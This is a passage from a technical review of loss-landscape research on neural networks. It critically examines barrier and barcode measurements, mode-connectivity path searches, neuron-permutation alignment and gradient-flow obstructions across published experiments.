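For very small networks, the sampling method of Barannikov and colleagues covers the whole box of weights. In 2019 they trained networks to reproduce a sum of four sine and cosine waves at 101 inputs, with a mean squared error and a penalty on the squared weights. The upper ends of the bars fell as they added layers of two neurons:

| Hidden layers | Upper ends of the bars |
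|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 2 | 0.35–0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1–0.3 |

They emphasise that the largest loss in the box was typically around 200 or more, so all the bars lie in a tiny lower part of the range. But extreme weights produce those large losses, so a better comparison is the error of a network that always outputs zero, which is about 0.73 on this task. The bars of the smallest network end at 75% to 90% of that value, so a training run on that network may have to give up most of its progress to leave a minimum. With three layers the figure is 14% to 41%. Each extra layer also adds weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

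Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved how fast the barrier must shrink with width in one type of network. It has n inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, each with an input weight vector no longer than 1, and a penalty on the absolute size of the output weights. The loss must be convex in the network's output and have a bounded slope, as cross-entropy does. Between near-optimal weight settings, the barrier is then at most a constant times

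m^(−1/(n+1))

The path in the proof uses the same method as the XOR example. Along it, neurons with similar input weights merge, the freed neurons form a good smaller network, and the output weights shift to that network. More neurons help because some of them must then have more similar input weights.

With one input the theorem is exact, and networks with at least four neurons have no barrier. With n > 1 inputs, halving the bound takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ times as many neurons, which is 8 times for two inputs and 2⁷⁸⁵ times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The barriers in Baturin's small experiments were far below the bound. Among 720 pairs of trained networks with at least 16 neurons, the best path never rose more than 0.00002 above the chosen loss level.

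Other theorems require a width that depends on the amount of data. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes Nguyen's 2021 proof that every sublevel set is connected if one layer has more neurons than there are training examples. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that means a layer of at least 50,001 neurons.

### Ten minima per architecture

Draxler and colleagues made the classic measurements for practical image classifiers in 2018. They trained ten networks of each architecture from different random starts, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes instead of ten. They connected the ten networks with path searches, took the highest loss on each path in the spanning tree, and averaged these values.

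The simplest architectures were convolutional networks (CNNs) with one to three convolutional layers. The others were ResNets, which have a skip connection around every few layers, and DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. In the table, CNN-12 has one convolutional layer with 12 channels, CNN-48×3 has three layers with 48 channels each, and the number after "ResNet" is the number of layers. These are training losses on CIFAR-10:

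| Architecture | Loss at minimum | Loss at saddle | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-12 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 0.0953 | 1.2 |
| CNN-96 | 0.3324 | 0.3900 | 0.0576 | 1.2 |
| CNN-48×3 | 0.0918 | 0.1164 | 0.0246 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.2045 | 0.2086 | 0.0041 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.0162 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.0031 | 0.0060 | 0.0029 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 0.0119 | 6.5 |
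| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 | 4.8 |

The saddles of the deep networks are very low compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on this task. Test error rose by at most half a percentage point along the paths. Draxler and colleagues concluded that saddles get lower as networks get deeper and wider, until the barriers essentially vanish.

The networks at the two ends of a path computed different functions, since any two ResNets or DenseNets shared at most 70% of their misclassified images. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) attributes the connected valleys to the network's symmetries, which are changes such as rescaling or reordering neurons that leave its output unchanged. Symmetries can't turn one network into another that makes different errors, so they can't be the whole explanation.

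ResNet-56 breaks the trend, reaching a lower minimum than ResNet-44 but with a measured saddle more than twice as high, at 0.0141 against 0.0060. Its saddle is also higher on CIFAR-100, at 0.298 against 0.212. Draxler and colleagues report standard deviations below 10%, so chance differences between runs are an unlikely cause. However, the measured heights are upper bounds, and the search may have found worse paths for the deeper network.

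The conclusion about width depends on which number one compares. On CIFAR-100, widening the single-layer network from 12 to 96 channels lowers the saddle by 0.57, but it lowers the minimum by 0.56, so the barrier hardly changes. The choice matters even more when the architectures differ:

| Architecture (CIFAR-100) | Loss at minimum | Loss at saddle | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-12 | 1.6167 | 1.9029 | 0.286 | 1.2 |
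| CNN-96 | 1.0549 | 1.3304 | 0.276 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 0.255 | 7.0 |

ResNet-56 has by far the lowest loss at the saddle, which makes its surface look the easiest. The difference between the losses at the saddle and the minimum is about the same as for CNN-12. The ratio of those losses makes ResNet-56 the hardest to escape from. The ratio is the right measure if the training noise shrinks with the loss, because the escape time then depends on the ratio's logarithm, which is about twelve times as large for ResNet-56 as for CNN-12. Yet ResNet-56 ends with a training loss nearly 40 times lower than CNN-12's and misclassifies 30% of the test images, against 51% for CNN-12.

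Draxler and colleagues also recorded when the loss in each training run first fell below the average saddle. The earliest crossing was at epoch 69 of 136, for CNN-12 on CIFAR-100, and the ResNet-44 runs on CIFAR-10 crossed at epoch 122. For every architecture, the loss crossed only after the first scheduled learning-rate cut. The loss was therefore above the saddles that separate the final minima for at least the first half of training, so those saddles could not have confined the run during that time.

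### Bars with and without skip connections

In *Loss Barcode*, Barannikov and colleagues measured bars instead of average saddles. They used ten minima at each depth for fully connected networks with 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 layers of 32 neurons. On both MNIST and FashionMNIST, the bars got shorter and the TO-score fell as depth increased. They also compared six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 7,000 to 117,000 weights. The saddles got lower as they added channels, and dropped faster when they added layers.

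Batch normalisation lowered both the minima and the saddles of the convolutional networks at every depth tested. Lower saddles alone do not show that a minimum became easier to leave, because the length of a bar is the difference in loss between the saddle and the minimum.

The experiment on skip connections used ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers and versions of the same networks without the skip connections, which are called plain networks here. With skip connections, the bars shrank as the networks got deeper. In the plain networks they grew. Doubling the number of channels at 56 layers shortened the bars of both types. The end points of training differed too:

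| Layers | Training loss, with skips | Training loss, plain | Test accuracy, with skips | Test accuracy, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| 56 | 0.0021 | 0.016 | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| 56, double width | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 110 | 0.0013 | 0.153 | 94.1% | 82.6% |

At 110 layers, longer bars do coincide with harder training. The plain network classifies only 94.9% of its training images correctly, and its training loss is 120 times that of the ResNet. At 56 layers, the plain network classifies 99.5% of its training images correctly, so its lower test accuracy comes mostly from poorer generalisation.

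Even at 110 layers, the long bars may be a result of the training difficulty and not its cause. Barannikov and colleagues searched for paths with a single bend and trained the bend with the same procedure they used for the networks. The bend is itself a plain 110-layer network, so anything that keeps such a network from reaching a low loss in training, such as gradients that shrink as they pass back through many layers, also keeps the search from finding a low path. The measured bars would then be long even if the true saddles were low. Training may also have stopped before reaching a minimum, in which case the bars start from the wrong points.

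Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024) also removed the skip connections from ResNet-20 in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, but their result seems to point the other way. They evaluated the loss on two-dimensional slices around trained networks and computed each slice's barcode. Without skip connections, accuracy fell from 92% to 90% and the slices contained more saddles, but the average bar was shorter.

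Removing the skip connections adds short bars, which pull the average bar length down. The slice Xie and colleagues show for the ResNet has one minimum and no saddles, so its only bar belongs to the global minimum. That bar never ends, so the software must have cut it off at some high loss. For example, one bar of length 10 has an average of 10, but adding nine bars of length 0.1 lowers the average to 1.09. The TO-score, which uses the longest finite bar, would rise from 0 to 0.07 when the skip connections are removed. In another experiment, they gave a network a physics equation to solve and made the equation harder. The number of saddles and the average bar length then rose together, so neither a rise nor a fall in the average is a reliable sign of difficulty.

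These results are all correlations across a few architectures. The barcode experiments cover five fully connected networks, six convolutional ones and eight with or without skip connections. Within a series, the deeper networks also have more weights and usually end at a different training loss. No experiment changed the saddle height while holding the other properties fixed.

### The embedding argument

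Barannikov and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why bars get lower in larger networks. It uses the fact that a larger network can contain a smaller one without changing its loss. Adding a neuron with zero weights doesn't change the network's output, and neither does adding a ReLU layer that copies the previous layer's activations. The copying layer does add to the penalty on squared weights, which the researchers correct for. *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022) establishes a general relation of this kind between the critical points of shallower and deeper networks.

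Let p₁ be a minimum of the smaller network and h the upper end of its bar. The theorem says that the corresponding minimum of the larger network has a bar with a lower upper end. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the best path in the smaller network from p₁ to a minimum p₂ with lower loss. It peaks at h. Place the whole path in the larger network.
2. The end points may now be saddles. Run gradient descent from each of them, with a small nudge if necessary, to reach minima p₁′ and p₂′ of the larger network.
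3. Join the pieces into a path from p₁′ up to p₁, along the old path to p₂, and down to p₂′. The two new pieces never rise above the old end points, so the joined path still peaks at h.

The theorem bounds the upper end of the bar, but the bar can still get longer. Suppose the smaller network has a bar from 0.30 to 0.50. In the larger network, the minimum might drop to 0.05 and the saddle to 0.45. The upper end is lower, as the theorem requires, but the bar's length has grown from 0.20 to 0.40. The TO-score measures length, so it can rise even where the theorem holds.

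The proof also doesn't show that the upper end gets strictly lower. The joined path peaks at h, and the height falls below h only if the larger network has a lower path around the old saddle. Adding depth to the two-weight network doesn't create one. With a third weight set to 1, the old minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different sheets of minima in the three-weight network, and the height between them is still ½.

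The argument also needs p₁′ and p₂′ to be minima with different losses. If both descents end at the same minimum, the joined path is a loop and doesn't show how to leave it. If both end at zero loss, neither has a lower loss to reach, as in the network with two hidden units, where both old minima lie on one connected set. The obstacle is then gone, which fits the general claim, but the theorem has no bar left to compare.

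If the losses differ, the bound applies to whichever of the two new minima has the higher loss, which may not be the one reached from p₁. For example, suppose p₁ has a loss of 0.30 and p₂ has 0.20, and the descents end at 0.05 and 0.15. The joined path then leads from p₂′ down to p₁′, so it bounds the bar of p₂′ but not that of p₁′. The larger network may also have minima that descent from an embedded network never reaches, and a single long bar among them is enough to raise the TO-score.

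The theorem can't explain the contrast between ResNets and plain networks either, because both can contain shallower versions of themselves. In a ResNet, a new block with zero weights passes its input through the skip connection. In a plain network, a new layer can copy its input, although batch normalisation makes the copy only approximate during training. The theorem's argument therefore predicts lower saddles with depth for both types, but the bars of the plain networks grew, and Draxler and colleagues measured a higher saddle for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-44. The theorem concerns minima that descent reaches from an embedded smaller network, while the experiments compare networks that started from separate random weights and may have ended far from any embedded smaller network.

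## Dependence on the starting weights, the training recipe and the minima sampled

The loss barcode of a practical network comes from a few training runs, so it depends on which networks those runs produced as well as on the loss surface. Different random starting weights or a different learning rate would produce different networks.

### Barcodes from a small sample

The network with the lowest loss in a sample gets the endless bar, even if it is far from the global minimum, because the sample contains no network with a lower loss to search for a path to. None of Gamst and Walker's 320,000 runs reached the global minimum, so the endless bar in a barcode of those networks would belong to a poor minimum.

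One more training run can change the barcode in two ways. Suppose a sample contains network P with a loss of 0.02 and network Q with a loss of 0.05, and the path between them peaks at 0.20. A third run ends at R, with a loss of 0.01, and the searches find a path from R to Q that peaks at 0.09 and one from R to P that peaks at 0.20. Q's bar, which ran from 0.05 to 0.20, now ends at 0.09, and P, which is no longer the lowest minimum, gets a bar from 0.02 to 0.20.

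| | P and Q only | With R |
|---|---|---|
| Bar of P | [0.02, ∞) | [0.02, 0.20] |
| Bar of Q | [0.05, 0.20] | [0.05, 0.09] |
| Bar of R | none | [0.01, ∞) |
| TO-score | 0.106 | 0.127 |

With R included, Q can reach a lower loss over a lower barrier, so its bar shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04. P is no longer the lowest network, so its infinite bar becomes finite, with length 0.18. This is now the longest finite bar, so the TO-score rises even though the loss surface has not changed.

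Adding a network to the sample can shorten an existing finite bar but can't lengthen it, because a bar ends at the lowest peak among the paths to networks with lower loss. Even with perfect path searches, the finite bars from a sample are therefore either correct or too long. The TO-score can rise or fall, because each new network also adds a finite bar.

Barannikov and colleagues treat a measured barcode as a random draw from a distribution of barcodes. To measure the variation, they repeatedly computed barcodes for a ResNet from samples of four networks, once with CIFAR-10 and once with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They ranked the networks in each sample by loss, then measured how much the loss at the minimum and at the upper end of the bar varied among networks of the same rank. They conclude that the barcode is robust and doesn't depend on the random starts. They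 also found the estimate quite stable as they added more networks. Using small samples saves a lot of computation, because four networks need only six paths, while 40 would need 780.

The test shows that draws made in the same way give similar results, but it can't reveal an error that all the draws share. Minima that the training recipe rarely reaches will be missing from every draw. If the path search overestimates heights, it does so in every draw.

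Path search results aren't always repeatable either. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, ran AutoNEB four times with the original code and settings of Draxler and colleagues. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas Draxler and colleagues had reported 0.0324 for ResNet-20.

Both results can be right, because Draxler and colleagues averaged the peaks on a spanning tree, which replaces poor paths with better ones, while Tian and colleagues report single searches. A poor search is less likely to distort a bar, because the bar ends at the lowest of several peaks. But the second-lowest network in a sample has only one lower network to reach, so a single search determines the length of its bar.

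### Two loss levels in a small GPT

The sample of minima matters most in the experiment with a small GPT of 10 million weights, whose runs ended at two levels of loss. Barannikov and colleagues trained it on 100 million examples from OSCAR, a multilingual text collection, using the same setup for all four random seeds. Training for more epochs did not bring the higher-loss runs down to the lower level, and path searches between the two levels found no low-loss path.

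The researchers suggest that the ratio of data to weights is responsible. Their largest image classifier has more than 300 weights per training image, and a network that large can in principle have a low path between any two of its minima. The GPT has ten training examples per weight. They argue that language models of this kind have poorly connected loss surfaces.

Later measurements on transformers such as GPT-2 make this explanation less likely. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five text collections, with five random seeds. Each run processed about 983 million tokens (pieces of text), or about 33 per weight. Before measuring the barrier between two networks, the researchers rewrote one as an equivalent network closer to the other. They then measured how far the loss on held-out text rose above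 a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. They did this for two training algorithms: AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step, and Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

| Training algorithm | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier with one trained bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26–0.45 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18–0.43 | 0.01–0.06 |

The ranges cover the averages for the five text collections. In a slightly larger version of the model, the loss at the ends of the path was about 3.5, so a rise of 0.05 is small. Language models trained on many more tokens than they have weights can therefore have paths with only a small rise in loss between models trained from different random seeds.

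Rewriting a network in this way is valid when measuring a bar, because an equivalent copy of a lower network has the same loss as the original. A search from one of the upper GPT runs could therefore aim for whichever copy of a lower run was easiest to reach. Barannikov and colleagues do not describe doing this.

Tian and colleagues found paths with a different method, which moves one network towards another a layer at a time:

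1. Move one layer a small step towards the same layer in the other network.
2. Rescale the layer so that its weights have their original variance. Averaging unrelated weights shrinks the variance, which makes further training harder.
3. Train for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and rescale again.

The method repeats these steps until the layer has almost reached its destination, then moves on to the next layer in the order data flows through the network. On CIFAR-10, it connected small image transformers trained from different seeds by paths along which the training loss stayed below 0.1, in at least ten repetitions with different pairs. To check for narrow peaks, the researchers measured the loss at 50 points on each segment of one such path.

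The search's success depended on the order in which it moved the layers. Moving them all at once worked for a small digit classifier but failed for ResNet-18. When the layers were moved in sequence, the highest loss between two ResNet-18 networks was 0.04, and further tuning brought it below 0.006. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used the same method on networks that add numbers modulo 97, and the loss stayed below 0.0015 in ten repetitions.

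In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, a related search connected two image generators to each other, and likewise two models that match images with captions. The search failed when the researchers replaced Adam with SGD in the training steps, even though the networks at the ends were the same. The GPT search may have failed for a similar reason.

These results don't settle the GPT case, because its runs ended at different levels of loss, and those with higher loss may not have reached minima. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared training runs of language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. Training was highly consistent across seeds, with some outlier runs. The split of the four GPT runs into two loss levels therefore looks unusual and may come from their training recipe.

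Unstable training can produce such a split. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports four runs that differed only in their seed and were trained on text with added noise. Two of them diverged, meaning that the loss rose far above its earlier lowest value and stayed there for at least 600 steps. None of 20 seeds diverged on clean text. A run that diverges can finish at a high loss even when no high saddle blocks its path to a lower one.

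The GPT experiment is therefore good evidence that the seed can affect the final loss, but weak evidence that a high saddle separates the two loss levels. Repeating the search with equivalent copies, or one layer at a time, would be a stronger test of the saddle claim.

### A small constant learning rate

Changing the training recipe also changes which minima are sampled. Barannikov and colleagues trained two groups of eight small ResNets with 195,000 weights each. One group used a constant learning rate of 0.0001. The other used annealing, starting at a much higher rate that then fell to 0.0001. They searched for paths between all 28 pairs in each group and repeated the experiment on SVHN.

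| | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, annealed | SVHN, constant | SVHN, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Epochs | 4,500 | 300 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Training loss | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.0061 | 0.0034 |
| Test accuracy | 72.7% | 80.6–80.8% | 90.0% | 94.2% |

In both experiments, the constant-rate group always had higher saddles than the annealed group. On CIFAR-10, where the two groups had the same training loss, the group that did worse on new images therefore had longer bars. The paper gives two values for the annealed test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

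Barannikov and colleagues conclude that bars computed from training data alone can indicate which networks will generalise better, and suggest choosing the model with the lower barcode. The experiment supports this only as a comparison between two groups of networks trained with different recipes. Anything else that differed with the recipe, such as the size of the weights or the sharpness of the minima, would also separate the groups. The results don't show whether networks with shorter bars have higher test accuracy within a group.

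The path searches may also have favoured the annealed group. They placed a single bend between two networks and trained it with the annealed recipe in both groups. The bend was therefore the same kind of network as the ends in the annealed group but not in the constant-rate group, and this mismatch may partly explain the constant-rate group's higher peaks. Barannikov and colleagues note that finding a low path from some of the constant-rate minima can require an arbitrarily large budget, even if such a path exists.

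The heights also don't show that one group was harder to train. All the networks classified more than 99.9% of their training images correctly. The constant-rate runs needed 15 times as many epochs, but their learning rate was up to 100 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 500 times smaller on SVHN. Such a small rate would slow training even on a surface with no barriers.

For each dataset, both groups had the same architecture, training images and penalty on large weights, so they lay on the same loss surface. The recipe changed only which minima the researchers sampled. A TO-score computed from such a sample therefore doesn't depend on the architecture alone.

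Combining the groups could change the bars again. On CIFAR-10, some constant-rate networks probably had a higher loss than some annealed ones, so their bars could end at the peak of a path to an annealed network. The searches covered only pairs within a group, and a path between groups might have a lower peak than any they found.

The training algorithm can also determine which minima a run reaches. Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which a barrier separates the minima that different algorithms reach. The network has two ReLU neurons without biases. Its training inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, and every target is non-zero. A ReLU neuron without a bias can't be active on both x and −x, so at zero loss each neuron must be active on one input from every pair.

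If the neurons exchange roles on one pair of inputs, then at some point along the path one neuron's input weights must be perpendicular to x, so it responds to neither input. The other neuron responds to at most one of them, so the network outputs zero for at least one input and misses its target. If that target is 1 and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the loss there is at least ½. This is a lower bound, which path searches can't provide.

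AdamW's weight decay limits the largest entry of each weight matrix, while Muon's limits the largest singular value. Zhang and colleagues chose the data so that these limits favour different ways of dividing the inputs. The AdamW and Muon solutions are then separated by a loss barrier of at least ½, but both have zero loss, so the barrier harms neither run. In large networks the two algorithms' solutions can be much better connected. On a path between a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, the measured loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55.

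### Twin runs

A tiny change to the starting weights can send a run to a different minimum. In the two-weight network, a run from (0.5, −0.499) ends on the branch where both weights are positive. If both starting weights are 0.001 lower, at (0.499, −0.5), the run ends on the branch where both are negative. The straight line between the two endpoints has a barrier of about ½. The same change after the run has left the saddle, for example at (0.5, 0.5), makes almost no difference.

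Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this sensitivity in practical networks. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps and, at a chosen step, made a copy and changed its weights slightly. Both networks then continued training with the same batches, the same random changes to the images and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change to the weights, the two networks stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from that change alone. They measured the linear barrier using 11 evenly spaced points on the line between the two networks and averaged it over three runs.

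The size of each change is given relative to the size of the network's weights at the start. A change of 0.01% at the start reliably produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight out of about a million was enough. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training (125 steps). Halfway through training, only changes of 10% still produced a barrier.

The direction of the change made little difference at the start. Random changes and changes that imitated one extra training step both led to high barriers. Increasing the learning rate more slowly over the first steps, or using a wider and shallower network, made the twins less likely to separate, but even the two together did not remove the barriers. The main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and that a penalty on large weights makes it less stable, but the appendix reports the opposite for both.

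Distance alone does not create a barrier. Kwok and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then continued training it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 1%. The twins ended up about 40 apart in weight space, yet the barrier between them was zero to two decimal places. Earlier training did not always make twins more stable, as some language models had higher barriers after longer training on general text.

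The twins in the main experiments reached similar test accuracies, between 88% and 90%, so the high barriers don't mean that either twin was hard to train. The barriers are also linear, so a low curved path may still connect the twins. But the experiment shows that a tiny difference can change the sample. Two researchers who use the same seed on hardware that rounds numbers differently could end up with different networks and so with different barcodes.

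### Reordering neurons

Some linear barriers come only from the order of the neurons. For example, one network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0). Its first neuron has input weights (1, 0) and output weight 1, and its second has input weights (0, 1) and output weight −1. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order computes the same function. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, both neurons have input weights (½, ½) and output weight 0, so the network outputs zero for every input. Swapping the two neurons in one of the networks makes them identical and removes the barrier.

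In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order explain most linear barriers between independently trained networks. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), they proposed that such networks lie in a single, approximately convex region of low loss once their neurons are suitably ordered.

Git Re-Basin is a set of methods by Ainsworth and colleagues for finding that order. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes the usual approach as an assignment problem. The algorithm scores how similar each neuron in one network is to each neuron in the other, then chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It can find the best matching for a single layer efficiently. In a deep network, reordering one layer changes the scores in the next, and there is no known efficient way to solve the whole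 problem exactly. The algorithm therefore matches one layer at a time while keeping the others fixed, and repeats.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that reordering works for shallow fully connected networks and, under certain conditions, for VGG networks and ResNets. The conditions matter, as the barrier between Kiss and colleagues' ResNet-20 networks stayed large after reordering. Kwok and colleagues found that reordering did not lower the barriers in their twin runs. They argue that the twins had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found a lower barrier.

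Transformers need more than reordering because they have many other ways to store the same function. Theus and colleagues use two of them:

- An attention head, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token influences another, multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves the product unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix can go between the two if its inverse goes there as well.
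- Transformers pass a vector for each token from layer to layer and rescale it to a standard length. Rotating this vector doesn't change its length, so rotating it everywhere and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the output unchanged.

A rotation mixes all the entries of the vector, so no reordering of neurons can undo it. Theus and colleagues remove the freedom inside each attention head by comparing the matrix products, then search for the rotation, head order and neuron order that bring two networks closest. They report low or zero linear barriers between image transformers and between GPT-2 models. But Zhang and colleagues still measured linear barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 after the same kind of alignment, and reducing them required a trained bend in the path.

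Alignment also can't remove a difference in what two networks have learned. Zhao and colleagues note that linear connectivity often fails outside image classification, and that language models that aren't linearly connected to each other can generalise differently.

### Regions that gradient flow cannot leave

Sometimes a low path exists that training is unable to follow. In the two-weight network, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, studied what a similar rule does to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Take a neuron with input weights w and a single output weight a. Doubling w and halving a leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss has no slope in the direction of such a rescaling. Under gradient flow this keeps the quantity

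c = |w|² − a²

constant, where |w| is the length of w. The starting weights determine c, and the whole run must respect it.

If c is negative, a² is at least |c|, so a can never reach zero or change sign. Nurisso and colleagues call such a neuron pathological. With ten of them, the weight settings that gradient flow can reach fall into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate regions, one for each combination of signs. Many of these regions are equivalent because they differ only in the order of the neurons. Counting equivalent regions once leaves 11, one for each possible number of positive output weights.

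One example is a network with two hidden neurons that has to learn −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. If both neurons have c = −0.1 and positive output weights, the network cannot produce a negative output. Its best option is to output zero, which gives a mean squared error of about 1.17. In the experiment, this network fitted the target poorly. When one neuron had c = +0.1 instead, its output weight changed sign during training and the network learned the target.

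The stuck network has a path out along which the loss never rises. Suppose the input weights of both neurons have shrunk to zero. Small changes to the weights can only produce outputs of zero or more, so this is a local minimum. But while a neuron's input weights are zero, its output weight can move from positive to negative without changing the loss. The input weights can then grow towards (1, 1), and the loss falls to zero. The bar of this minimum therefore has length zero, and a barcode would show no obstacle. Gradient flow still can't leave, because the first part of the path is flat.

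The rescaling symmetry also means that the problem can't be detected from the starting loss. A neuron with |w| = 1 and a = ½ has c = ¾, and halving w while doubling a turns c into −¾. The neuron still computes the same function, so the loss doesn't change, but its output weight can change sign only when c = ¾.

Nurisso and colleagues also trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons on a small medical dataset for classifying breast tumours. They varied how many neurons had a positive c and repeated each setting with 100 random starts. The average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive c rose, and it depended on that number rather than on their share of all the neurons.

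This obstacle is unlikely with ordinary starting weights. A neuron with hundreds of inputs has hundreds of input weights but, in these networks, only one output weight, so |w|² is usually much larger than a². Nurisso and colleagues found that for common ways of choosing the starting weights, the probability of a pathological neuron is negligible when the network has many inputs and many hidden neurons. If the network has more than one input and more than one output, the reachable set is connected whatever the sign of c.

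The rule is also exact only for gradient flow on the unmodified loss. Larger learning rates and mini-batch noise let c drift, Adam doesn't conserve it, and a penalty on the weights changes it directly. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer, because in deeper networks neighbouring neurons share weights, so the constraints can't be treated separately for each neuron.
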